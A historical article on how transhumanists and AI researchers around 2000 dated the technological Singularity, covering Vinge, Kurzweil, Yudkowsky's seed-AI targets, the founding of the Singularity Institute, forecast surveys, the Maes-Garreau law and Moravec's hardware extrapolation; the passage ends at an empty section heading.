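# Singularity timelines around 2000 and their effect on careers, funding and AI projects

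## What was meant by the Singularity around 2000, and who was preparing for it?

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which the course of history becomes very hard to predict. Around 2000, a small network of transhumanists, people who favour using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan, expected it within a few decades. Some of them were trying to bring it about, and in July 2000 three people founded a nonprofit for that purpose, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Members of the network wrote down many dates, but they did not all mean the same event by "Singularity", and a year in one of their documents could be a prediction, a deadline or part of an appeal for resources.

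### Two meanings, two dates

Most of the network took the word from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who presented a paper on it at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave artificial intelligence as one of four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces might join people and computers so closely that the users would count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. Vinge thought any of these would bring people to a point where their old models of the world stopped working. He believed science-fiction writers had already run into that point as "an opaque wall across the future".

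Vinge knew the word had an earlier use. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann remarked, in Stan Ulam's paraphrase, that ever-accelerating progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had only normal progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

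In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) again centred the Singularity on acceleration, defining it as technological change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He held that the rate of progress doubles about every decade, so that 25 calendar years would bring a century of progress at the 2001 rate. The sum works if one counts ten years at twice that rate, ten at four times and five at eight times (20 + 40 + 40 = 100). The same count over ten decades gives a little over 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, which is Kurzweil's figure. He granted that such a curve has no mathematical break and that growth stays finite. His Singularity is the stretch where the curve looks almost vertical to an unenhanced human, so dating it requires a judgement about how steep the curve must be.

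Kurzweil's later forecast shows how much the Singularity's date depends on its definition. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and then to "soar past it". He called this "just the precursor" and set the Singularity at 2045, the year in which newly created machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the 2045 date rests largely on hardware. A thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, and the world would be spending about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, so each year's purchases would add at least 10²⁶ computations per second. Kurzweil extended this growth until the total seemed large enough to transform society. Under Vinge's definition, the same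 forecast puts the Singularity some fifteen years earlier, at around 2030, when machines pass the human level.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist who became the network's most prolific planner, kept Vinge's definition and added a practical one. His strategy document *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), published on 1 January 2000, described the goal as the existence of at least one "transhuman", a mind beyond the human level, with enough power to prevent catastrophe. A superhuman mind that arrived too late or could not act would therefore not count as success.

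In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky sorted Singularity thinking into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon (Vinge's unpredictable future) and the intelligence explosion. Their mild forms support one another, but their strong forms conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to 2099 assumes that the trend will continue after superhuman minds arrive. But if those minds speed up research, progress will depart from the trend, and if nobody can predict what they will do, a forecast for 2099 is worth little, so the trend can at most help estimate when such minds will arrive.

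### The intelligence explosion and the seed AI

The argument that one superhuman machine would quickly lead to much more capable ones goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quoted at length. In the 1960s Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself, and each version would be a better designer than the last. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

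Good's reasoning gives grounds for expecting a further step after the first, but it does not establish how large the later steps will be. In his 2007 post, Yudkowsky used the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction to state the missing condition, which is that each improvement must lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each leads to only half of one, the gains run 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, and the total never exceeds twice the first gain. If the average stays above one, the process grows until it meets physical limits. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about whether this average is above or below one, and in 2000 nobody could measure it.

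A simpler version circulated among the enthusiasts. Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ*, a guide from about 2001, describes a generally intelligent AI that learns to design computer processors. It designs one twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and finishes the next design in half the time. If the first design took a year, the second would take six months and the third three, and the endless series would fit inside two years. Worley therefore called the Singularity the time when technology progresses "infinitely fast". The example assumes that every doubling is as easy as the one before, and that factories can build each chip as quickly as the AI can design it. Worley relied on nanotechnology, manufacturing at the scale of atoms and molecules, to make the chips that quickly.

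Unlike Good's machine, which starts above the human level, a seed AI starts below it. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky later founded, credits him with the term. In a May 2000 notice carried by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he explained it as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code". Programmers first write a system that is less intelligent than they are but can work on its own design. The system improves itself a little, including its skill at making improvements. It then uses that improved skill to find changes it could not have found before, and repeats the process until it passes the human level.

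Seed AI is Good's feedback loop started with a less intelligent machine, which makes a large difference to any predicted date. A team that believes in seed AI only has to build a program that can improve itself, rather than one as intelligent as the team, because the program is expected to do the rest. This requires the extra assumption that a program less intelligent than its programmers can find improvements they missed, and can keep finding them as it becomes more intelligent.

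### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

People who took these ideas seriously met mostly by email, and their largest meeting place was the Extropians list. The Extropians were libertarian, very optimistic transhumanists. *A double feature on the extropians*, a retrospective on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among their prominent members. Most of the list's traffic was discussion, but some members wanted to prepare for the Singularity. In September 1998, den Otter argued in *Singularity mailing list* for watching the key technologies closely and acquiring wealth "by any effective means" to set up a research facility. Another member, Mitchell Porter, responded by opening a separate list on the nature of superintelligence.

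The following spring, Yudkowsky (1999) went further in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announcing a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He reported three recurring complaints about the Extropians list: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. His list would be for projects, businesses and requests for help. He ruled out debate on whether a future was desirable in principle, and nearly all discussion of ethics. Members had to bring time, brains, influence or money, and since he thought the movement had too little money relative to its brains, he expected to relax the standards for "any random millionaire" who was interested. A few days later, Yudkowsky (1999) clarified in *Singularitarians policy* that people who only read the list were also welcome, as long as they were trying to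 bring about the Singularity.

The launch date was 11 April 1999. The list's charter gives "Sunday, March 11th", and some later chronologies repeat the March date, but the 11th fell on a Sunday in April, not March, and the announcement is from 5 April.

The list's name had a specific meaning for its members. Worley defined a Singularitarian as someone who "advocates and works to produce the Singularity", which excluded people who merely thought it would happen. He also described Singularitarians as working only on the technologies that would lead to the Singularity and leaving other advances until afterwards. For people who followed that rule, the expected date affected what they worked on, because the sooner they expected the Singularity, the more of their other research they could postpone.

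A third list, SL4, was more open to theory. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the level for people at ease with superintelligence on Yudkowsky's scale of the future technologies people can contemplate calmly. In a message of October 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that the scale was meant to measure "what *didn't* shock you anymore", but admitted that nearly everyone used it for what fascinated them. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with moderators who preferred advanced topics to repeated basics. In March 2000 a member forwarded a Washington Post article about the fears of Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, that new technologies might lead to something like human extinction. One reply came from Greg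 A (2000), who ran a software company and recommended its technology as part of the answer.

By then Yudkowsky had proposed, in *The Plan to Singularity*, a nonprofit that could take donations and pay people to work full-time. He founded it as the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, aged twenty, with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel. Its tax filings gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its goals stay benevolent as it grows more capable. Yudkowsky became the institute's research fellow, and by January 2001 Brian Atkins was signing himself as its director (Atkins, 2001, *Re: Looking for an archive*).

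All this involved few people, though the surviving figures allow only a rough estimate. The archive behind *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* holds about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over some eight years, or roughly 44 messages a day. Activity varied a great deal. Statistics forwarded in Wilson (1994), *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, show 24 messages from 21 people during one quiet spell that year. Two thousand is a generous upper limit for the wider circle, since it includes people who posted once and people with no interest in building an AI. The lower limit is the institute's three founders. An undated page for SL4's chat room promised "a dozen or more people" at any time. An active core of some dozens would fit these numbers, but that is only an inference.

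### Forecasts, targets and dates that depended on money

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. This was a forecast of what he believed would happen regardless of what he or his readers did, and events could prove it wrong. He gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for thirty years. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the same window, but only as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. Worley recorded a similar qualification among Singularitarians, most of whom agreed that if 2030 passed without a Singularity, a disaster had probably prevented it.

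The year 2010 in *The Plan to Singularity* is a target date. Yudkowsky wanted to finish a seed AI by then, and preferably by 2005, to get ahead of technologies he considered more destructive, above all nanotechnology. He wrote of the target that "this is not the most likely date", and added that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on being able to wait until 2020. The project missed its deadline, since there was no seed AI by 2011, but this does not show that Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong, because he had not offered 2010 as a forecast. Setting the target still implied that 2010 was possible, and critics can fairly ask why it seemed so.

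The same document ties its dates to funding. Yudkowsky expected the institute to begin with one or two full-time developers and to grow, with a major sponsor or grants, to a couple of dozen staff. He warned that this "may not be enough to reach Singularity in 2005 or 2010", although with unlimited time it probably would be. The early dates therefore depended on a bigger operation than the one he expected to start with. A conditional date is harder to check than an unconditional forecast, because if the money never comes, nobody learns whether it would have been enough. Yudkowsky was also asking for the money, which is not evidence of bad faith but is a reason to look for an estimate he gave when no donation was at stake. After the institute was founded, he added a note to the plan suggesting that a private team might manage with fewer resources than he had thought.

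Dates easily lost these qualifications as they passed from one text to another. In his FAQ, Worley gave 2005 to 2010 as the range of the earliest "predictions" for a hard take-off, a very rapid rise from an ordinary AI to a superhuman one. Yudkowsky had named 2005 and 2010 as targets. Worley did not say whose predictions they were, and some Singularitarians may well have sincerely expected a hard take-off in those years, so the match alone does not prove that the range came from Yudkowsky. But a newcomer reading the FAQ could not tell that the best-known document containing these dates presented them as a deadline.

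## When did transhumanists and AI researchers expect it?

Most people who published a date in the 1990s and 2000s expected machines to reach or pass human intelligence between 2010 and 2050. The few earlier dates came mainly from Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, and later surveys provide no evidence that AI researchers in general expected it that soon.

### The dates, person by person

The table below draws mostly on AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, lists only statements that combine a date with substantial reasoning, and it leaves out arguments that AI is impossible, so sceptics look scarcer there than they were. The entry for the computer scientist Michael Bukatin comes from his web page *Futurist Thought and Singularity* (2010), and Robin Hanson's from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). For the AI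 researcher Ben Goertzel the source is a magazine article by Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*

Hans Moravec was a roboticist, Dani Eder took part in early online discussions of the Singularity, Peter Voss ran an AI company, and Shane Legg was an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind.

| Person | Year of statement | What was predicted | Date or interval | Kind of statement |
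|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1970 | Human-level AI | 1993, give or take a decade | Forecast |
| Moravec | 1978 | First machines able to think as well as a human | About 1988 | Conditional on software keeping pace with hardware |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Forecast (he would be surprised by a date outside it) |
| Eder | 1993 | Singularity | 2035 | Extrapolation of trends |
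| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Calculation from hardware trends |
| Bostrom | 1997 | Superintelligence | First third of the 21st century | Claim that the date is plausible |
| Bukatin | About 1998 | Technology good enough for the Singularity | Late 2010 to late 2014 | Gut feeling |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | AI built without his leadership | 2020 | Conditional forecast |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | Completion of his own project | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
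| Singularity Institute | 2001 | Singularity | 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Forecast |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Machines that match human intelligence | 2029 | Forecast |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity, as he defined it | 2045 | Forecast |
| Voss | 2007 | Human-level AI | Within ten years, probably within five | Forecast by a developer |
| Moravec | 2009 | AI that rivals human intelligence | Well before 2050 | Forecast |
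| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI | 2028 | Expected (average) date |
| Goertzel | 2010 | Human-level AI | Around mid-century, plausibly sooner | Reading of three surveys, not a personal forecast |
| Hanson | From about 2012 | Human-level ability in most AI subfields | More than 200 years away | Implied by other experts' estimates of past progress |

Several of these people made weaker claims than a single year suggests. Bostrom argued in 1997 that it was plausible to expect superintelligence by about 2033, and added in 2008 that he did not put the probability above one half. In a 2000 paper, he asked readers to take seriously the prospect of human-level AI before 2050. Neither paper gives a most likely year. Vinge did not single out a year within his 25-year window.

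In 1978, Moravec projected that a computer as powerful as a human brain would be cheap within ten years, and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software development "kept pace". In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and again in 2009, he gave 2050 as the latest date. Kurzweil and Legg changed their predictions less. Kurzweil backed his 2029 prediction with a bet against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, and Legg still stood by 2028 in 2012.

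Bukatin instead predicted when technology would be good enough for a Singularity, though people might not use it to create one. He had noticed that people grow more conservative over time and push their predictions further into the future. On 25 December 2010, as the period he had predicted began, he resolved not to do the same, and pointed to better programming tools and a growing stock of free software components. In May 2020, he updated the page to say that the Singularity had not happened.

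Goertzel was trying to build general intelligence at the time, but his 2010 article reports only other people's estimates. He and his co-authors concluded that many informed people thought human-level AI was likely around the middle of the century, and that the belief that it was "just around the corner" was no longer fringe.

Hanson reached a far later date by asking a different question. Over some years he informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come towards human ability in the past two decades. About half of the answers were between 5 and 10 per cent, and excluding subfields that had already passed human level, only one was as high as 10 per cent. Of the six experts who also commented on whether progress was speeding up, only one thought it was. Reaching human ability would take 200 years at 10 per cent every twenty years, and 400 years at 5 per cent. Ten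 or so informal answers are a small sample for such a long forecast. AI Impacts saw merit in asking experts about progress they had witnessed, but noted that similar questions in a larger 2016 survey did not, at first look, imply such long timelines.

### Yudkowsky's dates from 1996 to 2001

Yudkowsky published more dates than anyone else in the table, and he used them for different purposes. In 1996, as a teenager, he wrote *Staring Into the Singularity*, which included a calculation that gave a date of 2021. According to AI Impacts, he combined the trend in computer hardware with a simple model of machines that speed up their own improvement.

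By September 1999 Yudkowsky was using the year 2020, with the label "CRNS". When someone on a mailing list asked what the letters meant and where the date came from, he answered that they stood for "Current Rate No Singularity", and that he thought AI researchers would need until 2020 "if I'm not running things". He hoped to have it done by 2005 under his own leadership.

*The next 100 months*, a scenario posted to the Extropians list late that year, set similar events a little later. In its dated news items, a "Singularity Institute" announces on 6 July 2007 that it is testing an AI, and the public shows almost no interest. A seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. No such institute existed when the scenario was posted. The scenario is a story and doesn't commit anyone to a forecast, but people on the list were evidently already imagining 2008 in some detail.

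Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* followed in January 2000. It set a target, but he thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would advance at "a more relaxed rate".

Early in 2001 a list member remarked that the expected date seemed to keep getting closer. It had been 2035, then 2025, and was now 2008, before the list member would have retired or paid off the mortgage. Yudkowsky replied that the mortgage might still need paying, because "the range still goes up to 2020", but that 2025 now seemed ridiculously late. The exchange may exaggerate how far he had moved, because the list member did not say who had given the earlier dates, and 2035 was Eder's. But 2020, which in 1999 had been Yudkowsky's estimate for a world in which he did not run the project, had by 2001 become the latest date in the range.

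The institute's range that year was 2005 to 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Yudkowsky explained some years later that he had arrived at such a range by starting with his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outwards until the Singularity no longer seemed very likely to come earlier or later. This is a reasonable way to admit uncertainty, but it depends on the first guess. He added three years at one end and five at the other based on what felt unlikely to him, not on any record of how far such guesses usually miss.

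His account is a recollection, so it is weaker evidence than a private estimate from 2001 would be, but it suggests that he did expect the Singularity within about fifteen years and that the early dates were not only meant to raise money. It also suggests that the institute's headline dates were on the optimistic side of his own view, since 2008 and 2010 both fall in the first half of his 2008 to 2015 range.

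In a 2001 version of *Staring Into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky denied that he "projected" a date. He had a target date of 2005, which he thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting with $100 million a year, and the institute hoped to finish around 2008. That year was also the institute's likely date and the earliest year in his actual guess. This overlap makes it harder to treat the forecast as an independent check on the plan, since a planner who expects to succeed will naturally predict success near the deadline.

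Yudkowsky later disowned these writings and told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. By May 2006, Bob Seidensticker, a member of the SL4 list, was describing him as "very skeptical of future predictions" and asking what could be done about irresponsible ones. Yudkowsky thought he couldn't fix popular futurism and said he had "larger fish to fry".

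### What surveys found

Individual predictions cannot show what a whole field believed, and AI Impacts knows of no survey on the question between 1972 and 2005. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 AI and computer scientists when a computing system would show adult human-level intelligence. Fewer than a third expected it by 1992, almost a third chose 2022, and the rest thought it would take longer. The next surveys came at least five years after the Singularity Institute was founded, and each sampled a different kind of group.

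In 2005 the sociologist William Bainbridge reported the views of 26 contributors to a series of reports on "converging technologies", meaning nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. He asked when people would have the computing power and scientific knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The median answer was 2085. According to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, the contributors were mostly experts from government, national laboratories, universities and companies, and few worked on AI.

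The following year the organisers of AI@50, a conference on the field's fiftieth anniversary, asked participants when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41 per cent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 per cent "never". It is uncertain whether these answers suggest that the AI profession rejected early dates, because accounts differ on who responded. Goertzel and colleagues describe the respondents as a handpicked group of academic AI researchers, while Luke Muehlhauser, who later directed the Singularity Institute, thought many of them were probably students. Nobody seems to know how many people took part. The wording may also have led participants to give later dates, since "every aspect" of intelligence could include consciousness.

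People already interested in the subject gave earlier dates. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein ran a one-question online survey, asking, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He received 888 responses, and AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* reports that roughly half gave a year before 2050. His sample was the largest of these early surveys but was poorly defined, since it consisted of "friends" of an unspecified kind.

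Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel chose their sample more carefully. In March 2009 they questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a Washington conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks that a human can. All but four were doing AI research. Participants gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that an AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports medians of 2020, 2040 and 2075. Respondents may have pictured tests of different difficulty. Some asked which version was meant, and the organisers steered them towards an hour-long conversation because a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one.

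The three also asked what would happen if someone spent 100 billion dollars a year on AGI. Respondents' predicted dates moved by only a few years, though AI Impacts notes that a typing error gave some participants a figure of one billion. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several feared that so much money would slow the work by diverting researchers to fundraising and administration. Goertzel and colleagues considered this scepticism sincere, since the respondents would have gained from the spending. By contrast, Yudkowsky thought that a hundred million dollars a year would give him a reasonable chance of success by 2005. His case differed in that he wanted the money for one small team that he believed already had the right approach, whereas several AGI-09 respondents objected specifically to concentrating funds on a single approach.

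Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) reported in *How long until human-level AI?* that participants disagreed strongly about the timing and even the order of the milestones. Some participants thought Nobel-quality science would be easier for a machine than passing the Turing test, because to pass it the machine would also have to hide its superior abilities and imitate human quirks.

LessWrong's readers were closer to the Singularity Institute than any of these groups, and their dates were among the latest. In the site's 2009 poll of 166 people, the median year for the Singularity was 2067. The organiser, who wrote as Yvain, explained in *survey results* that the mean was the year 9899 because one person had answered 100,000. The poll of 1,090 people in Yvain's *2011 Survey Results* had a median of 2080, with the middle half of the answers between 2050 and 2150. Yvain suspected that an earlier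 question mentioning the year 2100 had drawn answers towards it, and moved that question once 104 people had responded, but this made no significant difference. One reader's analysis found that the members most involved in the community gave somewhat earlier dates and were more likely to give a date at all.

These medians don't show what the same people would have said in 2000. By 2009 the institute's preferred year had already passed, and most LessWrong readers, whose median age was 25, had been at school when the institute began. The questions also differed, since a Singularity may come well after a machine passes the Turing test. For a rough comparison, the AGI-09 researchers put even odds 31 years ahead, which would be 2031 if counted from 2000, and their 10 per cent date would become 2011. On that reckoning, a group of people trying to build general AI would have given the institute's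 likely date a low probability. This assumes that the researchers would have expected the same number of years to go in 2000 as in 2009, which nobody measured.

The choice of respondents affects the result. Among published forecasts since 2000 in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date for human-level AI was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers know the most about the subject, but people who expect quick success are also the most likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* suggests that this selection makes experts' dates too early by decades. People who volunteered predictions in public also gave dates about ten years earlier than similar groups who were surveyed.

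Agreement between surveys is weak evidence for any date. Grace, who led AI Impacts, thought the surveys agreed mostly because people talk to one another and hear the same famous predictions (Grace 2015).

### Did forecasters choose dates that suited them?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, suggested that the dates reflected the predictors' hope of escaping death. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, he wrote that Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to do this by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in Austria in 1993, Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted that this would become possible, and compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

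Kelly therefore gathered predictions of the Singularity and found that half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming a lifespan of a hundred years. From this and similar observations by the journalist Joel Garreau, he derived the "Maes-Garreau Law", under which most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them.

Kelly's law is much weaker than Maes's finding that forecasters chose dates close to the end of their own lives, which would be a striking coincidence. Any date before the forecaster's death satisfies Kelly's law, so a thirty-year-old can name almost any year in the next half-century. Also, "half of the cases" is not "most", even assuming everyone lives to a hundred.

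Critics also found his data poor. He gave no references for the dates. He listed Bostrom under 2004, although Bostrom had spread his probabilities over the whole century and beyond. He gave Yudkowsky's date as 2005, the bottom of a range, and Marvin Minsky's as 2070, although Minsky had also said "5 to 500" years. He left out Alan Turing and I. J. Good, perhaps because they had written about intelligent machines without using the word "Singularity". People who expect no Singularity for a century have little reason to publish a date, so any such collection will contain too many early dates.

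Some people did compare the dates with their own life expectancy. The reader who teased Yudkowsky in 2001 had worked out that seeing 2035 would mean living to 83, which "would be a stretch". But this reader was judging other people's dates, and the theory is that forecasters adjust their own dates to fall within their lifetimes. Yudkowsky is a poor example of that, since he would have been in his mid-twenties in 2005.

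*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the idea on a better collection of predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which included a date for its arrival. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. In 55 cases, he and Kaj Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of the 55 dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

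AI Impacts later removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the collection, added a few others, and tested the claim another way, by comparing people's ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If people predict that AI will arrive at the end of their lives, a seventy-year-old should expect a much shorter wait than a thirty-year-old. Across the 65 remaining predictions, the correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds that wishful thinking could affect predictions of mind copying or a Singularity more, because those might save people from dying and human-level AI would not in itself. Maes had looked at predictions of mind copying, but her data is gone, so nobody can check whether the claim holds for them.

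Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about twenty years away. That is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to refute the prediction during the researcher's present career. AI was predicted to be 16 to 25 years away in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). They called this weak evidence of a preference for that distance. They were more troubled that expert and non-expert predictions looked so alike, and that experts often differed from one another by fifty years. They thought a lack of feedback was a likely reason. According to research on expertise, experts judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI decades ahead does not.

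They then compared the whole collection with the 15 predictions that had already failed. The two sets looked similar, so they concluded that recent forecasters probably shared the faults of earlier ones. AI Impacts argues in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that this does not follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions are shorter on average than the full set, even though forecasters behaved the same way each time. So if the failed predictions and the full set look alike, forecasters' habits must have changed over time, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

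A direct comparison partly supports their conclusion. AI Impacts split its cleaned collection of predictions at the year 2000 and compared how far ahead each group had placed AI. The two groups were very similar. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce. Only the six predictions from before 1980 stood out, because all of them expected AI in less than thirty years. The similarity fits Bukatin's impression that people keep pushing the date back, since the predicted date moves later if people keep placing AI the same number of years ahead.

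Forecasters who keep placing advanced AI the same number of years away may be learning nothing from the passing years, but they are not necessarily being irrational. The expected wait for a radioactive atom to decay stays the same no matter how long it has already lasted, and someone could reasonably think of an AI breakthrough the same way. The comparison between earlier and later forecasts is also limited where it matters most for the Singularity Institute. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, and AI Impacts classed none of the forecasters from before 2000 as AGI researchers.

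Several dates in the table fit the habit of predicting it about twenty years ahead. When they were given, Yudkowsky's 2021 was 25 years away, his 2020 was 21, Kurzweil's 2029 was 24 and Legg's 2028 was 19. The institute's "2008 or 2010" does not fit, because in 2001 it was only seven to nine years away, soon enough that the forecasters would have to answer for it. Fear of dying too soon is an equally poor explanation for a date given by someone who was about twenty-one.

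## What reasoning led to dates before 2010?

In the late 1990s, people who estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated the fall in computer prices mostly arrived at dates in the 2020s or later. Yudkowsky arrived at 2008 because he also thought that a mind needed far less computing power than the brain seemed to use, that he knew how to write the software, and that nanotechnology was arriving quickly. He believed AI had to come before nanotechnological weapons, so he had a reason to aim for 2010 or earlier even if success by then was unlikely.

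### Hardware extrapolation

The hardware method has three steps: estimate how much computing the brain does, extend the trend in computer prices, and find the year when a machine of that power becomes affordable. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based the first step on the retina, because engineers had already written vision programs that did similar work. A retina makes about ten million detections of edges and motion a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS.

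Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's chess processing was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so the check shows only that the estimate was not absurd.

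For the second step, Moravec found that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. A typical AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS available. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a 200,000-fold increase, or nearly 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 at one doubling a year, or about 2024 at one every 18 months. Moravec himself estimated that a machine costing around $1,000 would reach that level in the 2020s.

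Assuming the use of a more expensive machine led to an earlier date. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to be powerful enough within a decade, by about 2008. He doubted that anyone would use them for AI, since they cost tens of millions of dollars and "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". The hardware trend therefore allowed a date of 2008, but only for someone who had a supercomputer and knew what software to run on it.

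Other forecasters used similar methods. Kurzweil's date of 2045 also depends on how much computing a dollar will buy. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared several estimates of the brain's processing power and then considered how people might create the software. Neither gave a specific year before 2010.

The weak point was the assumption that AI would arrive when the hardware did. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) noted that Moravec's examples of steady progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing power. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster machines would not bring solutions to those problems any closer. Moravec replied that most human intuition is unconscious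 and needs vast amounts of both computing power and knowledge, but that under the conditions of the time, power was "the pacing factor for AI".

Hanson then asked whether Moravec would dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's example, if a thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough computing power in year 20, ten researchers with machines costing $10 million a year would have it in year 14. But he did not think ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. The same objection applies to a small team that hopes to finish early on cheap hardware, since it would also have few people to do the trial and error.

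A large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the predicted date relatively little, because computing power keeps doubling. In the same commentary, the transhumanist Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Reaching the higher figure takes fewer than seven more doublings, or about ten years at 18 months each. Moravec's own estimate also rose a hundredfold over two decades. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled putting the brain at 1 trillion operations a second in 1974, 10 trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. The last increase barely changed his date for affordable machines, because prices had been falling faster than he had expected.

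The dispute over software was much harder to settle. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power of the day. He also thought that existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. On his view, hardware trends could not predict when AI would arrive. It might be far off, or it might need only the right idea, which Yudkowsky believed he had.

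### Why Yudkowsky moved from 2025 to 2008

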